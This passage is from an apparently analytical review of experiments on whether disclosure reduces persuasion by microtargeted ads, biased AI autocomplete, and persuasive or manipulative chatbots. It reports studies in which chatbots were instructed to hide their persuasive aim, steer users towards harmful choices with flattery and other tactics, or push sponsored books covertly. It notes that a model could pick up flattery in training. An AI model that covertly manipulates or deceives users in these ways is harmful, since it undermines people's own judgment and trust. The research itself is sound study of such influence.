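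In the second and third studies, the popup read, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", and said that such content was probably a result of psychological microtargeting. The instructions explained microtargeting and presented the popup as coming from a browser extension that had compared the ad with the participant's answers to a personality test.

The table shows how much more persuasive people found matching ads than other ads, and how much of this advantage disappeared with the popup. The differences are in points on a five-point scale. The surviving share here is a share of the advantage from targeting, not of the ad's whole effect.

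| Study | People | Advantage of matching ads | Drop with popup | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 0.88 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.78 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.63 |

Only the drop in Study 2b was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the popup had no meaningful effect, but this depends on the smallest effect they chose to count as meaningful, a 5% reduction in the persuasiveness of a matching ad. Average ratings were around 2.7 or 2.8, so a 5% reduction is about 0.14 points. Targeting had added only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so in Study 2a a drop of 0.14 would have removed more than 90% of the advantage. The studies had at least a 95% chance of detecting a drop of that size, so they were well equipped to rule out a popup that removed nearly all of the advantage, but much less able to detect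 one that removed a third.

The same problem affects their equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is reliably smaller than a stated margin. The margin was 0.126 points in either direction, a software default, and the researchers had not planned the test in advance. All three drops counted as practically zero, but in Study 2b the interval used for the test extended to a drop of 0.115 points, two thirds of the advantage from targeting. The paper's title is accurate, since the popup did not eliminate the advantage, but all three estimates suggest a modest reduction, averaging a little under a quarter of the advantage.

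People also rated the ads' persuasiveness by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". Carrella and colleagues defend such ratings by citing evidence that ratings of anti-vaping ads predicted how susceptible people were to vaping much later. But a voter could admit that an ad suits her and still refuse to let it change her vote. The researchers raise the possibility that she might take the popup as confirmation that the ad suits her. If people corrected their political opinions but not their ratings of the ads, the studies would have missed the correction.

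Some participants may not have wanted to correct anything. They knew that the targeting relied on answers they had given in earlier surveys on the same platform, which is less objectionable than secret tracking. Those who did want to correct may not have known enough about themselves to do so. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, asked women which of ten beauty ads targeted their personality type, extravert or introvert. Women were right 64% of the time after filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and 90% of the time after filling in one on extraversion and seeing their score. In a second experiment, the extraversion questionnaire helped even without the score, but a description of extraversion did not. The women had to think about how extraverted they were, not just know that the advertiser had targeted that trait.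 Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether spotting a targeted ad makes it less persuasive.

### Sentences that finish themselves

AI autocomplete can influence people while they are expressing their own opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. For the others, GPT-3, a language model, suggested continuations whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions steered the suggestions towards one side. The researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence because the suggestions otherwise tended to agree with writers who held the opposite view. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey moved towards the side the suggestions favoured. Jakesch and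 colleagues compare this to a default, since the assistant makes some views easier to express than others.

The same group of researchers then tested whether a warning helps. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

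In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided, and a second got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing unaided. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone can't account for all of the shift. Attitudes also shifted among the people who saw suggestions but accepted none of them, about 30% of that group.

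The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who wrote with them moved from their earlier opinions towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not move. Some people got a warning about the bias before writing and others got a debriefing straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

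The researchers didn't find that the warning reduced the shift, but they could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth, because the participants were spread over four topics and at least four groups. A large reduction seems unlikely, though, and the result surprised the researchers, who had expected the warning to work.

The messages met at most some of Wilson and Brekke's conditions. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, that the team had warned people to be careful because the AI was going to be, or had been, biased. A writer who believes this still doesn't know whether her opinion has moved, or by how much. Most participants rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking, and Dolan reports that a majority of those who saw the biased suggestions considered the AI reasonable and balanced.

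These answers help explain why the effect persisted. An employee who keeps a default pension contribution because she trusts the adviser who set it knows what she is relying on. But someone who denies that an assistant affected her opinion can't have considered its influence and decided to accept it. She may well have found some of its arguments convincing, and to that extent the assistant persuaded her in the ordinary way. That doesn't explain why the suggestions had a larger effect than the list.

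In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing with such an assistant. They interviewed 19 people during replays of their own writing sessions and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then turned to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion and developing its idea. A topic was more likely to appear in the final text if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers allowed for words that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

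People can edit only the text they see. Suppose a teacher has been warned that her writing assistant favours testing. She is about to write that tests make her pupils anxious when the assistant suggests a line about fair university admissions. She deletes the line and explains why admissions aren't fair. Her essay is now about admissions, and she may never think of the anxious pupils again. The warning doesn't tell her what she would have written without the suggestion.

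This is only a plausible account of why the warning failed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may have changed their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or remembered one side's points more easily. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work better if it appeared alongside each suggestion. That could help people who forget the warning once they start typing, but it would not tell them how much their opinions had already changed.

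### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also make an influence stronger. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, others if it was high. Estimators who learned that their adviser gained from high estimates discounted the advice, but not by enough, partly because advisers inflated their suggestions more when their conflict was disclosed. These advisers may have expected a discount or felt that fair warning entitled them to exaggerate. Estimators who were told about the conflict made higher estimates and earned less than those who were not.

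Like the anchored students, the estimators had no way to tell how much to subtract. Calculating the surviving share also assumes that disclosure leaves the influence itself unchanged, but in this experiment the influence grew. An experimenter who gave people the same inflated advice with and without the disclosure would miss how advisers respond to having to disclose, and would learn only how people respond to the notice.

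Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different obstacle in the six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). When advisers disclosed that they would gain if people followed their advice, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing now meant denying the adviser something he had said he wanted, or implying that he was corrupt. A patient might hear from her surgeon that he earns more if she has the operation, and then worry that asking for physiotherapy would seem like accusing him of greed. She knows about the bias and its direction, and she may even have worked out that physiotherapy is better for her, but she doesn't feel free enough to act on that judgment while he is sitting opposite her.

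The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later, when a third party rather than the adviser disclosed the conflict, and when the adviser didn't know that people had learned of it. None of these changes gives people better information about the bias, which suggests the extra compliance came from social discomfort. People may feel less of this discomfort with a chatbot that promotes sponsored products, since they are less likely to worry about offending it.

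### When survival counts against an influence

Biased autocomplete would look more honest than an ordinary speech if we judged influences by how much of their effect survives disclosure. Warnings removed roughly two thirds of the effect of the speeches and essays in the pooled forewarning experiments, something like half of the effect of an irrelevant number, perhaps a quarter of the advantage of a targeted ad, and no detectable part of the effect of biased autocomplete. The materials and measures differ too much for this to be a proper ranking, but people seem to resist best when they have an argument to answer. A developer who trained a model to keep its effect after disclosure might therefore teach it to avoid open argument and favour influences that people can't locate.

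A high surviving share counts in an influence's favour only if people could have removed the influence and chose to keep it. Telling people the size of the influence can test this. Suppose the warning about autocomplete added that people who write with this assistant end up, on average, half a point closer to its side. If the surviving share then fell sharply, many writers had probably wanted to remove the influence but hadn't known how much to correct for. If it stayed near 1, they might be content with their new opinion or still believe that the assistant affects only other people. Since half a point is an average, a writer whose opinion had not moved would overcorrect by subtracting it.

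## What happens when a chatbot's identity, aim or tactics are disclosed?

People can dispute the claims of a chatbot that argues for a policy, so a notice should work better against it than a warning did against biased autocomplete. In recent experiments, the result depended on what the notice disclosed. A label that only identified the source as an AI made almost no difference. Notices that disclosed an intention to persuade usually removed about half of the effect, and a display that showed a chatbot's tactics and hidden goal during the conversation removed nearly four fifths.

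### AI labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a short argument, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some people were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this rise by 0.11 points compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the effect.

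The label gave many readers new information, since only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument, while 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Yet the label made no detectable difference to how accurate people found the argument or whether they would share it. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust, and a label required by law would not include it. Older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

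Labels seem to matter just as little in conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 paper by Boissin, Costello and colleagues on dialogues in which a language model argued against conspiracy theories. People changed their minds by similar amounts whether they believed they were talking with an AI or a person.

Knowing that they are talking with an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could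 They Change Your Mind?* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) reports similar experiments by Tormala and Lu, in which people were more open to an opposing political message when they thought an AI had written it.

The law nevertheless mainly requires chatbot providers to disclose identity. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains this requirement but doesn't prescribe a design for the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the week before Article 50 began to apply and made their label hard to miss. Participants saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the information throughout the chat.

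Support for the policy rose by about half a point more with this label than without it. For their equivalence test, the researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label therefore plausibly removed at most about 2 points, or 16%, of the 12.6-point effect. This is much stronger evidence than the equivalence test for microtargeted ads provided, because that test's margin covered most of the effect of the targeting.

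The label probably failed in part because people already knew they were talking with an AI. Of those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label that had never appeared. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many people in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues didn't know an AI was involved until they saw the label, and it still had no detectable effect. Learning that an AI produced an argument gives people little reason to think that the argument is wrong or one-sided.

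### The chatbot's instructions

The second notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did give people such a reason. Each participant rated one of 60 British policies, talked with the chatbot for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They chose policies on which an earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had found strong persuasive effects, so that a notice would have an effect to reduce. The results may therefore not apply to issues on which people are harder to persuade.

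The chatbot ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and had the same instructions for everyone. They told it to persuade with new information, research findings and expert opinion, to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion, and not to tell users that it was trying to persuade them. The chatbot's server did not receive information about which notice each person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notice.

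The fuller card had the same AI label, followed by a highlighted statement that began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Below that, people could read which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had been told not to admit during the conversation that it was trying to persuade them. They could also read the first part of its instructions, quoted in full. They also learned that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. Banners above and below the chat repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

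This card reduced the rise in support by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The card was estimated to reduce the rise for all 60 policies, but the statistical model pulls the separate estimates towards their average, so the effects may be less consistent than they look. The reduction was about the same size when the researchers compared the card with no notice.

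About a fifth of the people who saw the card could not correctly recall its disclosure afterwards. If the card worked only on those who could, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the rise in support among those people by 8.6 points. About a third of the rise would then have remained among them, compared with half in the whole group.

In the chat, 15.5% of people who saw the card used a phrase of open disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. People who saw the card also stayed in the conversation slightly longer. They received more factual claims supporting the policy, about 8.9 each compared with 8.0, but were only half as persuaded.

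However, many people in the group without a notice had apparently worked out for themselves that the campaign's chatbot was trying to influence them. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed such an attempt, that group averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint of 4. The card raised the average to about 5.2. The surviving share of 0.5 therefore comes from comparing people who knew about the influence from the start with people who had partly guessed it. A chatbot whose aim is harder to guess might lose more of its persuasive effect when a notice reveals that aim.

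Few people concluded that the chatbot had manipulated them. Agreement that it had tried to do so rose from about 2.6 without a notice to 3.2 with the card, on a seven-point scale. So even people who had read that the chatbot had been ordered to conceal its aim disagreed, on average, that it had tried to manipulate them. But compared with people who saw only the AI label, they rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable and were 0.35 points more in favour of penalties such as holding the organisation publicly accountable.

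Outside an experiment, some people would also refuse to talk. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain rated outreach meant to persuade them as less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom. In Britain they were also significantly less willing to take part. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete two rounds, so they could not measure how many would refuse. If the card had halved the effect among people who stayed and led a quarter of people to leave at once, the campaign would have kept about 38% of its effect (0.5 × 0.75).

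Rauchfleisch and Jungherr classified 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate. They used one language model to extract the claims and another to check them against the web. In the earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the same kind of instructions. The card therefore halved the effect of mostly true information, although people could reasonably allow for what the chatbot left out, as they would with a barrister's speech.

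The order to conceal the chatbot's aim gave people another reason for distrust. A woman talking with a housing campaign's chatbot may not mind that it argues for more housing, since that is what campaigns do. But if she reads that it was also told not to admit this, she may wonder what else the campaign is hiding. If the campaign openly described its chatbot as an advocate, she would not have that reason for distrust, and the chatbot might keep more than half of its effect.

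A card like this is also only as reliable as the person who writes it. The researchers wrote an accurate one, but a campaign could describe its chatbot's instructions as milder than they are. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots. Those rules require adverts to name their sponsor and, if advertisers use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose the recipients.

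### Shorter notices

A much vaguer warning may work nearly as well as the full instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with people, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, xAI's Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The models argued against each person's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

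Some people read a short paragraph about language models in general before the conversation. It said that the models make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond providing accurate information, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. It did not mention the chatbot people were about to use. Across both experiments, this general warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 45.9%. The reduction was 48.1% when the results for a more specific warning were included.

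Orchinik and Rand tested the specific warning only in the second experiment. It added to the general warning which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. It reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The estimates are imprecise, but it makes sense that naming the side would add little. People can tell from a chatbot's first message that it is arguing for a higher minimum wage, but they may not realise that somebody instructed it to.

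The finding that the warnings halved persuasion is less secure than its narrow interval (37% to 59%) suggests. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction for each topic and type of appeal, then averaged the percentages. When they averaged points instead, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so this looks more like a quarter than a half. The two averages weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (interval 0.5 to 16.3).

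Another problem works in the opposite direction and may make the estimated share of persuasion that survives a warning too high. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, and the models argued against whatever people had first answered. Some of the recorded change would therefore have happened without any persuasion, and a warning can't remove that part.

Like inoculation, the warning went beyond disclosure by giving people reasons to doubt what a chatbot tells them. People's trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them distrust AI in general. But the experiments did not test whether the warning would also make people resist a chatbot that was correcting a false belief.

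In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested a notice of intent with that kind of chatbot. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then a GPT-4 model argued against it. Earlier experiments of this kind had presented the AI as neutral, so people might have deferred to a source they thought was impartial. To check this, the researchers told one group of 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Confidence in the theory fell by 9.1 points in this group, compared with 10.9 points among 333 people in the standard version.

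The share of the effect that survived is 0.83. In a separate experiment, confidence fell by 1.4 points when people chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Subtracting that drop lowers the share only slightly, to 0.81. But the interval for the difference runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more, so the share could be as low as 0.44 or well above 1. Costello and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a loss only if it exceeded half of the effect.

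Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either. But the fall in confidence was detectably smaller, at only 3.8 points, when the researchers instructed the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. In that version, the model used far more stories and metaphors, and more appeals to empathy.

The table compares the notices people saw before these conversations. The shares come from changes in people's own ratings, without subtracting any change that would have happened anyway.

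| Experiment | What the notice revealed | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | That the other party is an AI | 1.04 |
| Costello and colleagues | That the AI will try to change people's minds | 0.83 |
| Orchinik and Rand, general warning | That people can prompt AIs to persuade, and that AIs may be one-sided | 0.54 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full card | The aim, the side, the method and the order to conceal | 0.50 |

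The two notices that gave people grounds for suspicion, by mentioning one-sidedness or concealment, reduced the effect more than the plain statement of intent did. This may be a coincidence, since all three results are compatible with a true share of 0.5. The conspiracy experiment also differs in its subject. Whether the moon landing was faked is a question of fact, and evidence about it is just as relevant when an advocate presents it. On the minimum wage, people also have to decide how much different considerations matter, so an advocate's choice of emphasis gives them more to distrust.

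### Tactics revealed during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Kynnedy Smith and colleagues showed people a chatbot's tactics as it used them. They recruited 488 Americans to ask the chatbot for advice. Participants first rated eight statements for truth and confidence, such as that overworking can lead to better outcomes. They then chose a topic from among those with the lowest ratings. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

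About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, an on-screen notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked each reply that contained a tactic, including earlier ones. People who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, a sentence about how it might be affecting them, and the hidden goal it served. They could also open a summary of all the tactics and goals so far.

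People's belief in the statement moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, so about 22% of the effect remained. The interval for the difference between the groups is 7.9 to 16.3 points, so anything from about half of the effect to none of it could have remained.

Even the 3.3 points may not be persuasion that lasted after disclosure. Ratings could have risen partly during the first three replies, before the notice appeared. People were also steered to statements they had rated unusually low, and such ratings tend to rise when people rate the statements again. If ratings would have risen by 3 points without any chatbot, DISARM removed almost the whole effect, since the share of the effect remaining would be 0.3 divided by 12.3, or 0.02.

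Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one hidden goal. DISARM took its tags from this plan, so it did not have to detect the tactics. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them and a language model each independently labelled the same 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. Between the model and the researchers it ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, so the model was of no practical use for labelling.

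A company that deploys a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to disclose the chatbot's plans. There may also be no plan to disclose, because a model can pick up a habit such as flattery in training without anyone instructing it to. An interface like DISARM would then need a classifier to identify the tactics in a reply, and the researchers' own disagreement suggests that this classifier will be hard to build. If people who study manipulation often disagree about which tactic a reply contains, developers lack a reliable standard for training or checking one.

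It is also unclear whether the tags have to be correct. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a tag outright, and several felt that the tags matched what they had already sensed. The tags may have been accurate, or people may believe tags that look official. An experiment with some tags placed at random would help distinguish these explanations.

The effect of naming tactics is also hard to isolate because DISARM revealed the tactic and the hidden goal together. Suppose a man asks how to invest his savings, and a notice containing the word "manipulative" blocks his screen. It tells him that the last reply flattered him and that the assistant is trying to get him to take bigger risks. The second fact is reason enough to ignore the advice, even if he can't see what was flattering about the reply. A notice that revealed only the goal might have worked equally well, and Smith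 and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to any one part of the interface.

Participants seldom challenged the chatbot's motives. Of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, 4.6% did so, while 28.4% disputed its claims and 40.5% offered no resistance. Over a third of the messages were each person's first three, sent before they saw any notice. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

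Like an AI label, a tactic notice can be redundant. In the early trial, the chatbot manipulated people so blatantly that they often noticed without help and lost interest in the tags. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. The size of the reduction therefore depends partly on how well the chatbot hid its manipulation, and the same interface would probably help less against a cruder chatbot.

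After the main measurements, the researchers told all participants that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics on purpose, and revealed its hidden goal. Participants then rated its advice again on seven-point scales. Among people who had not used DISARM, willingness to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63. DISARM users had already been less willing, at 3.23, and fell further to 2.81. Even after the debriefing, people who had not used DISARM were more willing to follow the advice than DISARM users had been before it. The researchers did not ask about the original belief again, so the experiment doesn't show whether the debriefing undid the 15-point shift.

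This more explicit disclosure may have reduced general trust in AI somewhat. DISARM users' agreement that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 before the study to 4.18 after the debriefing. Among the other participants, it fell only from 4.60 to 4.54, even though they had also learned about the manipulation by then. Both groups became less comfortable acting on an AI's advice without checking it, which may be reasonable after talking to a manipulative chatbot.

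### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, seem to have found that a chatbot was more persuasive when it argued openly than when it hid its aim. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

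The open and covert conversations did not expose people to the same influence. People in the open conversation discussed the policy from start to finish, while users of the covert chatbot heard its arguments only if they happened to raise the subject. Treating the open conversation as the disclosed version of the covert one would give a surviving share above 10, but that figure would partly reflect this difference in exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A disclosure experiment should hold the first step constant and measure the second, but both differed in the eight-week experiment.

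Suppose the policy came up for only 5% of the people who used the covert chatbot. An average shift of 1 point across the whole group would then mean a shift of about 20 points for each person who heard the arguments, almost the same as in the open conversation. If the policy came up for half of them, the shift would be only 2 points each. To isolate the effect of disclosure, the researchers would have needed another group that used the same chatbot but was told what it was doing.

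The experiment does show that secrecy can limit how much persuasion a chatbot attempts, because this chatbot could stay hidden only by waiting for people to mention the policy. An open advocate can raise the subject itself, but people can then ignore it. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the political risk from chatbots because they assign people to conversations they might never have chosen. The surviving shares for chatbots have the same limitation, since they describe people who had agreed to take part in a study and listen to the chatbot.

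## Do people reverse a choice or belief when the influence is revealed afterwards?

Notices that come before or during a conversation change how people listen to it. If researchers reveal the influence only afterwards, people can only reconsider the result, because the disclosure came too late to make them argue with the message or resent it as they heard it. In recent experiments with AI chatbots, most people who had chosen to keep a product still kept it after learning that the chatbot had steered them. But people gave up new beliefs in conspiracy theories after a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims.

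A forewarning experiment has to compare separate groups, because a person can hear a speech for the first time only once. When the influence is revealed afterwards, researchers can instead ask each person whether they would keep their choice or belief now that they know how they came to it. This keep-or-reverse measure seems closer than the surviving share to what people want to know about manipulation.

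### Why late disclosure may change little

People may stick with a choice after learning what influenced it because they want to be consistent, have grown attached to what they chose, or have forgotten their reasons for choosing it. A woman who chose a car after talking with a chatbot may remember a month later that the car is safe, but not that the chatbot told her so. If she then learns that the chatbot's maker earned a commission, she won't know which of her opinions to re-examine.

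Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested whether people go back and adjust for a source they learn about late. They had 435 people read an invented news report about a waterworks that closed after dead fish appeared in the water. The report blamed a company for dumping chemicals, then retracted the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned about the source just before each statement and others only after it.

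When people knew the source in advance, they blamed the company more if the accuser was credible and less if the person retracting the accusation was credible. When they learned about the source afterwards, but before giving their final judgments, its credibility made no difference. Hey and colleagues think people form an understanding of an event as they read and later judge from that, without rechecking each piece of information. The experiment may have strengthened this tendency by asking people to interpret the events after each statement. A blogger's low credibility is also a weaker reason to reconsider than proof of deception.

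Still, the result is consistent with two other findings. A debriefing did not undo the effect of biased autocomplete, and 66% of the end-of-life default's effect remained when people learned about the default after choosing.

### Sponsored books

In early 2026, researchers at Princeton University ran the most direct test of whether people keep or reverse a choice after AI persuasion. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 popular titles, and told them that they would receive it. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, but did not tell most of the readers.

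Some people used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed the sponsored book first without promoting it. Another was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored book and never reveal that it was doing so. A third promoted the books just as strongly, but the researchers warned people in advance and labeled each promoted title "Sponsored." The last version had to persuade people subtly enough that they would not notice.

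The table gives the percentage of people in each group who chose a sponsored book, who reported noticing any bias, and who kept their book when the researchers offered them $1 instead. The researchers made this offer once before and once after revealing the influence.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Kept the book before the reveal | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
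| Chatbot, no promotion | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading chatbot, hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Random choice would have produced 20% in the first column, so the search page had little or no effect and the persuading chatbot had a very large one. The chatbot rarely made plainly false claims. The techniques most closely associated with its success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them blandly. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent, mainly because it toned these techniques down.

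The advance warning and labels reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Measured against the 26.8% who chose sponsored products with a chatbot that didn't promote anything, (55.5 − 26.8) / (61.2 − 26.8), or 83%, of the promotion's effect remained. The 95% interval for the reduction is compatible with anything from about 60% to just over 100% remaining. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, which weakens the comparison. Like the advisers who exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest, the chatbot sometimes used the disclosure to persuade, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

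Many people who saw the labels did not report any bias. The researchers asked those who did report bias to pick out the promoted books, and counted everyone else as having identified none. Accuracy was 35.1% with the labels, 17.9% without them and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its intent. These figures may understate what people knew, because the question asked about "bias" and someone could see a "Sponsored" label without thinking of it that way.

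### What it means to keep the book

After the first offer of a dollar, the researchers told people that the study was about manipulation and revealed which books had been sponsored. They then repeated the offer, and the second answer determined what people would receive. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used the search page.

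Before the reveal, people in the groups with a persuading chatbot kept their books about as often as people in the other groups, and the differences could be due to chance. The Princeton researchers conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. They argue that if it had pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, more of them would have taken the money. They also note that most people who had kept their book before the reveal still kept it afterwards. But the drop of 5 points is a poor measure of how many people regretted being steered.

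Of the 404 participants who used the persuading chatbot, about 152 kept their book at first, and 26 of those (17%) took the dollar after the reveal. Another five people switched from the dollar to the book, so the share of all 404 who chose the book fell by a net 5.2 points. Among people who had used the search page, about 133 kept their book at first, and 10 of those (8%) gave it up after the reveal.

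Even 17% may understate how often people reverse a choice they were steered into, because many of the 152 people who had kept their book had not been steered. Some had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored, and others would have chosen the sponsored book anyway. The chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points. If it influenced the same proportion of the 152, it changed the choices of only about 52 of them. If all 26 people who then gave up their book were among those 52, half of that group reversed their choice. The true figure could be much lower, since some of the 26 may have chosen a book that wasn't sponsored or changed their answer only because they were asked again.

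The choice between a book and a dollar is also a poor test of steering between books. Suppose a reader values one novel at $4 and another at $3, and the chatbot steers her to the second. She will prefer it to a dollar both before and after she learns about the steering, but she might well have swapped it for the first novel if the researchers had let her. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of recent decades, so many people probably lost little by taking the sponsored title.

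The stakes were even lower for most participants. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, but more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book. Some may have doubted that the book would arrive, and others may not have wanted any of the titles much. Their answers are not evidence of whether they endorsed the chatbot's influence.

The debriefing reduced the number of people who kept their book by as much in the group with labels as in the other groups, although people in the labelled group had supposedly known about the promotion all along. If they had fully understood the warning, they should have learned less from the debriefing. The researchers suggest that the labels showed people which books were sponsored but not that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. Alternatively, people may have taken the dollar because they disliked learning that they had been in a study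 of manipulation.

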